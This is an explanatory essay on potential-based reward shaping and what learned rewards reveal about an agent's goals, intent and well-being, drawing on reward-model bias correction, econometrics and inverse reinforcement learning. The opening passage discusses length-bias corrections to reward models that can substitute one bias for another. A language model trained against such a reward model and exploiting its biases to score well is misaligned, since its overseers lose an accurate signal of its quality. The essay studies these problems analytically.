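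Many corrections estimate the size of the penalty from data, and the estimate can depend on c(x). In the two-prompt example, suppose the better and worse answers have 300 and 100 tokens on prompt 1, and 400 and 500 on prompt 2. A standard method fits the scores as a multiple of length across all four answers and subtracts the fitted part. This gives a penalty per 100 tokens of 0.19 for the first reward model and 0.38 for the second. The two models agreed on every comparison before the correction, but after it the best policy gives the better answer to prompt 1 with probability 0.84 under the first model and 0.77 under the second.

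Lamparth and colleagues fix this by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before estimating the penalty. The estimate is then 0.6 for both models. This makes the correction independent of the potential, but it does not prevent bias substitution. Corrections can also change the overall scale of the scores, which has the same effect as changing β.

Pooling prompts can also hide a failed correction. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method for correcting length bias on five reward models. Across all prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter answers, three of them more strongly than they had favoured longer ones before.

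They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. The outcome also depends on the reference model, which determines what answers the language model is likely to produce after training. They recommend training or selecting answers with the corrected reward, then measuring both quality and other biases in the results. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another.

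## Do goals, intent and well-being survive a change of potential?

People often treat a learned reward as a description of what an agent wants. They may conclude that the agent is trying to reach B, that it dislikes C, or that it values B only for what comes afterwards. The table lists four reward functions for the four-state example that could be read in these ways. Each has a single non-zero reward and a curl of 1, so all four are shaped versions of the original rewards.

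| Only non-zero reward | Natural description of the agent | Left minus right, γ = 0.5 | Left minus right, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for A→B | It likes reaching B | 1 | 1 |
| −1 for A→C | It dislikes reaching C | 1 | 1 |
| 2 for B→D | It likes the step from B to D, and goes to B for that reason | 1 | 1.8 |
| −2 for C→D | It dislikes the step from C to D, and stays away from C for that reason | 1 | 1.8 |

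The four descriptions differ on which event the agent cares about, whether it is pursuing or avoiding something, and whether it wants to reach B for its own sake. At a discount factor of 0.5, the agent's behaviour fits all four equally well.

A suitable potential can remove the difference between means and ends. If it puts the rewards in advantage form, an agent that cared only about its next reward would still follow the whole plan, and no step would be a means to a later reward.

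Shaping does not change what the agent would choose from given options, or how much it would lose by choosing differently. For example, at A it would go left, and going right would lower its return by 1. Some of the disputed descriptions become definitely true or false once we restate them as claims about these choices and losses.

### Seeking, avoiding and using as a means

With only left and right available, "it seeks B" and "it avoids C" describe the same preference. A third option can distinguish the two descriptions. Suppose the agent can also go straight to D, and we agree to treat that as neutral. An agent that only sought B would prefer left to straight and be indifferent between right and straight. An agent that only avoided C would be indifferent between left and straight and prefer both to right.

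Suppose going straight has a reward of 0 and left and right keep their original rewards. The agent then prefers left to straight by 2 and right to straight by 1, and these margins are the same for every potential. If we treat going straight as neutral, the agent avoids neither B nor C. But this depends on which option we treat as neutral. If we choose right instead, going left is a gain of 1 and going straight is a loss of 1.

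We can test whether B is a means to something else by asking whether the agent would still go there if B were a dead end. Suppose the action at B now keeps the agent in B forever, with a reward of 0 at each step under the original rewards. Left is then worth 0 and right is worth 1, so the agent goes right, which shows that it had been going to B for what came next.

Explaining the old behaviour by a reward of 1 for A→B still makes right better than left by 1, provided the reward for staying in B is changed too. The potential that turns the original rewards into this one has Φ(B) = 4, so each step spent in B earns 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2 instead of 0. An endless series of such steps is worth −4, which makes left worth 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1, while right is worth 0. An observer who kept the reward for staying in B at 0 would value left at 1 and right at 0, and so might wrongly predict left.

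Whether B is a means therefore doesn't depend on the potential. Under any potential, staying in B forever is worth 4 less to this agent than going on to D. The agent's choices in the original environment don't show this, because staying in B was never an option. To find out, we have to observe the agent in the new environment or make an assumption about a step nobody has seen it take.

### Intent as a pattern of choices

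The dead-end test suggests defining an agent's intent as all the choices it would make, in every state, under every possible set of transition probabilities for the same states and actions. Shaping cannot change intent defined this way.

The pattern contains much more information than the agent's behaviour in one place, because it distinguishes an agent that likes slipping to B from one that doesn't, even though both behave the same way on the drier floor. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of methods for learning travel preferences from observed journeys, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) similarly point out that a model can match the routes people take without recovering their preferences. They add that a reward which reproduces current journeys may poorly predict the effects of a new toll or a closed road.

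Shaping preserves the pattern as long as rewards are assigned to transitions and not to actions. If we also include choices between lotteries over whole trajectories from the same state, the pattern determines the reward up to shaping and positive scaling. At a fixed discount factor, no definition based on such choices can distinguish between rewards more finely than this. Under such a definition, some agents have the same intent even though we might describe them differently. For example, a reward of 1 for A→B and a reward of −1 for A→C differ only by a potential of 1 at A, so they produce the same pattern, although being drawn to B and dreading C sound like different motives.

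If these motives led to different behaviour in some further circumstance, we could add that circumstance to the pattern. Changing the discount factor distinguishes means from ends in this way. An agent with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.9 would prefer left by 1 if it liked reaching B, and by 1.8 if it liked the step from B to D. This doesn't distinguish seeking from avoiding, because the first two rows of the table agree at every discount factor. In this example, seeking and avoiding are two descriptions of the same preference, unless they differ in how the agent works inside or in what its experience is like.

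### Predicting the effects of a policy

Economists use models of people's past choices to predict the effects of taxes and subsidies. Many reward functions fit those choices, so economists need to know which predictions depend on the potential. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) works out which predictions are the same for every reward function that fits. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) states the general principle that data can determine a quantity only if it is the same in all equivalent versions of an economic model. Otherwise, any single answer comes from the convention used to choose a version.

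Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated firm that decides each year whether to operate in a market. Entering costs 9, operating has a fixed cost of 5.5 a year, and a firm that leaves can sell its equipment for a scrap value of 10. An economist who sees only the firm's choices and its profits before fixed costs can't identify all three numbers, and usually sets the scrap value or the fixed cost to zero. Both assumptions reproduce the firm's choices exactly but give very different estimates of the other two numbers.

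The estimates are the true rewards with potential-based shaping applied. With a discount factor of 0.95, a potential of 10 in the market and 0 outside it adds 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 to the reward for entering, which turns the cost of 9 into a profit of 0.5. It subtracts 10 from the reward for leaving, which cancels the scrap value, and 0.5 a year from the reward for staying in, which raises the fixed cost to 6. These are the estimates with the scrap value set to zero. Changing the potential in the market to −110 gives the estimates with the fixed cost set to zero.

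Now suppose the government subsidises entry, either by paying a fixed 0.9 or by paying 10 per cent of the entry cost. In the true model, both subsidies reduce the cost from 9 to 8.1. The table shows the predicted chance that a firm outside the market enters when demand is weak, and the change in the firm's value. Without a subsidy, the predicted chance of entry is 73.0 per cent.

| Model | Entry cost | Fixed subsidy: chance of entry, change in value | 10 per cent subsidy: chance of entry, change in value |
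|---|---|---|---|
| True costs | 9 | 80.3%, 5.5 | 80.3%, 5.5 |
| Scrap value set to zero | −0.5 | 80.3%, 5.5 | 72.5%, −0.3 |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 113.5 | 80.3%, 5.5 | 99.8%, 89.8 |

The fixed subsidy adds the same known amount to each model's reward for entering, so the models still differ only by shaping. The percentage subsidy also multiplies the part of the entry cost that comes from the potential. A 10 per cent subsidy is therefore very large in a model where entry costs 113.5, but becomes a small tax in a model where the entry cost is −0.5.

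Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that only a few changes to rewards have predictable effects on choices regardless of the transition probabilities. We can add amounts fixed in advance, multiply all rewards by the same number, or add the same amount to every reward. Removing an option also has a predictable effect if the remaining options still lead to the same states with the same probabilities.

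We can predict an agent's choices correctly and still be wrong about its welfare. Suppose an intervention doubles every reward in the four-state example. The agent still goes left under every potential, now by a margin of 2. But the best value at A rises from 2 to 4 under the original rewards and stays at 0 in the advantage form, so we can't infer from behaviour how much the agent gains. If the intervention instead adds 1 to the reward for B→D, the best value at A rises by 0.5 under every potential.

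Percentage differences between returns are especially unreliable because they change with the potential. Under the original rewards, the return from going left is 100 per cent higher than from going right. With a potential of −1 at A and zero elsewhere, the returns become 3 and 2, and left is only 50 per cent higher. Gao compares this with a rise in temperature from 1°C to 11°C, which is 1,000 per cent in Celsius, 53 per cent in Fahrenheit and 3.6 per cent in kelvin. In the standard model of choice between products, changes in consumer welfare measured in money avoid the problem, because the arbitrary zero cancels in the difference and the response to prices fixes the unit. Levels of welfare and percentage changes still depend on the choice of zero.

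Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same contrast in data on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. In one version of their model, they assumed that the unknown costs and benefits of not planting were zero. In the other, they used resale prices to measure the land's value to its owner, which amounts to measuring the value function directly. Both versions gave the same long-run response of cropland to higher crop returns, an elasticity of 0.57.

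The two versions of the model gave opposite predictions for a policy resembling a fertiliser tax, which raised the cost of replanting by a tenth of the benefit of first leaving the land unplanted for a year. The version with zero costs predicted 32 per cent more cropland, and the version with resale prices predicted less. Under the zero-cost assumption, a year without crops appeared to raise the average cost of the next planting from 722 to 2,584 dollars per acre. This made the benefit negative and turned the tax into a subsidy. With resale prices, the cost fell from 1,229 to 1,119 dollars. The researchers also used the price data to reject the zero-cost assumption, although this test relies on resale prices being a good measure of what land is worth to its owners.

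These guarantees apply to a single decision-maker. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), when firms compete, even a fixed subsidy can have effects that past choices don't determine. The subsidy changes the recipient's choices, and a rival responds to those choices much as it would to new transition probabilities. Similarly, closing a road removes an option for each driver but also moves traffic elsewhere, so Tran and colleagues say predictions need a model of congestion as well as individual choice.

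### Does simplicity reveal the true goal?

Simplicity only partly settles what the agent wants. If a single reward of 2 for B→D explains everything the agent does, a version full of penalties and refunds looks contrived. Simplicity counts against an arbitrary potential, because describing one takes extra information, but it counts much less against a potential that we can calculate from the reward itself.

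Kolmogorov complexity, a general measure of simplicity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A short program can turn the original rewards into the advantage form by computing the optimal values. Given the environment, the advantage form is therefore at most slightly more complex than the original, even in a very large problem. Yet the original rewards describe an agent that gives up a small gain for a later one, while the advantage form describes an agent with no future gains to expect.

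*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that simplicity helps even less when the agent may be irrational, as people often are. The paper describes a person as a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Any reward function fits any behaviour with the right planner, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy.

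Preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude these absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann give three examples, each of which takes little more to describe than the policy itself:

- a planner that always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that maximises the next reward, with a reward of 1 for each action the person takes and 0 for every other action
- a planner that minimises the next reward, with the same rewards multiplied by −1.

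A sensible account of the person's goals and biases also has to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than these. It has a counterpart of about the same length, with the opposite reward function and a planner that pursues the opposite of its reward. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes a person who pursues a goal imperfectly from one who has the opposite goal and consistently acts against that goal.

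The sensible account may be the shortest description of the person's behaviour, but a short program can construct the absurd explanations from it, so a preference for simplicity would favour it only slightly at best. One weakness of this argument is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language that they can't define exactly. They conclude that inferring what people want requires assumptions about human goals or reasoning that observation alone can't supply. Assuming that the agent maximises its return would exclude the reversed explanation but leave the potential undetermined.

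### Could the agent contain one particular reward?

Some agents do contain a particular reward function. If a program stores the shifted rewards and plans with them, its memory holds a reward of 8 for C→D. An observer couldn't learn this from the program's choices, but could learn it by inspecting the program. Knowing the stored rewards would also let us predict what the program would do if someone changed its discount factor and left those rewards alone.

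However, many agents store no reward. A language model trained with direct preference optimisation stores a policy, and a Q-learning agent stores estimates of Q-values. If those estimates were correct, we could calculate average rewards from them, but some may not have changed since training began. Suppose a greedy agent receives the original rewards but starts with an estimate of −8 for the action at C, −1 for going right and zero for every other action. It always goes left, so it never visits C or corrects the estimate there. An inspector who trusted that estimate would infer a reward of −8 for C→D, when the true reward is 0.

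Researchers have made some progress in interpreting networks trained to produce rewards. According to Jenner and Gleave, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) measured how sensitive a network's output was to each part of its input, covered up parts of the input, and tried handmade inputs. These methods helped them understand the networks but had significant limitations. Michaud and colleagues suggested that reward networks may need quite different methods from networks that choose actions. Russell and Santos instead fitted a simpler model to a reward function and studied which features the model used. Jenner and Gleave object that the simpler model usually isn't equivalent to the original reward function.

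Sensitivity maps also depend on the potential. Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the network's output, so any feature that affects Φ can appear important. In the shifted form, a map would highlight the features that identify state C, even if they mattered only because of the potential of −8. Jenner and Gleave therefore recommend simplifying the reward by shaping before applying such methods. Much of the noise remained when they simplified learned rewards this way, so even a network that explicitly outputs rewards may not encode a simple goal plus a potential.

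These studies examined networks built to output a reward. They don't show whether a network trained only to choose actions represents a reward internally. If we found such a representation, we would learn how the agent computes its choices, and perhaps how it would respond to a new discount factor. But the finding wouldn't by itself make "seeks B" a truer description than "avoids C" if the two rewards led to the same choices in every circumstance.

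### Reward and well-being

A change of potential can reverse the sign of a reward, so a positive reward can't simply be read as pleasure or a negative one as pain. Adding up rewards over a run doesn't help. Without discounting, the rewards for going left and right add up to 4 and 1 in the original form, 0 and −1 in the advantage form, and 4 and 5 in the shifted form. By these totals, the agent is better off going left in the first two forms and right in the third.

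Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a measure that avoids this problem, although they don't discuss shaping. They define an agent's happiness at each step as its temporal-difference error, which compares the reward and the new value estimate with what the agent expected. One of their reasons is that adding a constant to every reward changes nothing important about the problem, so it shouldn't change whether the agent is happy. Once the value estimates have adjusted, the constant cancels out of the error, and multiplying the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the error's sign.

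The error is also the same under every potential if the value estimates shift along with the rewards, but a learning agent's estimates take time to shift. An agent that starts with every estimate at zero and goes right has an error of 1 under the original rewards and −3 under the shifted ones. By this definition, a designer who adds shaping can make a learning agent more or less happy for a while, even though the best policy stays the same.

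Daswani and Leike divide happiness into "payout", the amount by which a reward exceeds expectations, and "good news", an improvement in the agent's expectations about the future. In their example, Mary gets a free drink on a plane and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a pleasant payout, but the news is so bad that she is unhappy overall.

This division depends on the potential, even though the total doesn't. Suppose an agent always chooses to go right but slips to B on one in ten attempts, and this time it reaches C. Under the original rewards, it receives the reward of 1 that it expected, so the reward difference is 0. The expected value of the next state was 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 and C is worth 0, so the discounted value difference is −0.2. Under the shifted rewards, the agent receives −3 when it expected −2.6, a reward difference of −0.4. C is now worth 8 when the agent expected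 7.6, so the discounted value difference is +0.2. The total is −0.2 in both cases, but the shift makes the reward worse than expected and the next state better than expected.

*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018) argues that emotions in general are manifestations of this kind of processing. It describes the error as an estimate of how much better or worse the agent's situation has just become. That estimate has to include the reward for the step as well as the change in value, because in the shifted form the best available value rises from 2 to 8 as the agent enters C, but the error is still −1.

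Evidence from people doesn't yet favour temporal-difference error over reward as a measure of happiness. Daswani and Leike applied their definition to data from a smartphone experiment in which 18,420 people chose between guaranteed rewards and gambles and regularly reported how happy they felt. The average correlation with reported happiness was 0.56 for temporal-difference error and 0.59 for accumulated reward. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive because the expected rewards were close to zero, which made the two measures similar.

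The definition also implies that an agent that understands its world perfectly has an average happiness of zero, however good or bad that world is. Many people would reject this. If a life of fully expected pain is worse than one of fully expected pleasure, the temporal-difference error doesn't measure the difference. Daswani and Leike distinguish happiness from "pleasure", their word for the reward itself, but the sign of the reward depends on the potential, so an observer can't infer it from the agent's choices.

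Any measure of well-being that we infer only from an agent's choices has to be the same for every potential. Passing this test doesn't show that a quantity measures well-being, since regret passes it too. Daswani and Leike leave aside whether the agent has any conscious experience. The sign of an inferred reward, such as −3 for going from A to C, is not evidence of whether the step is pleasant or unpleasant for the agent.
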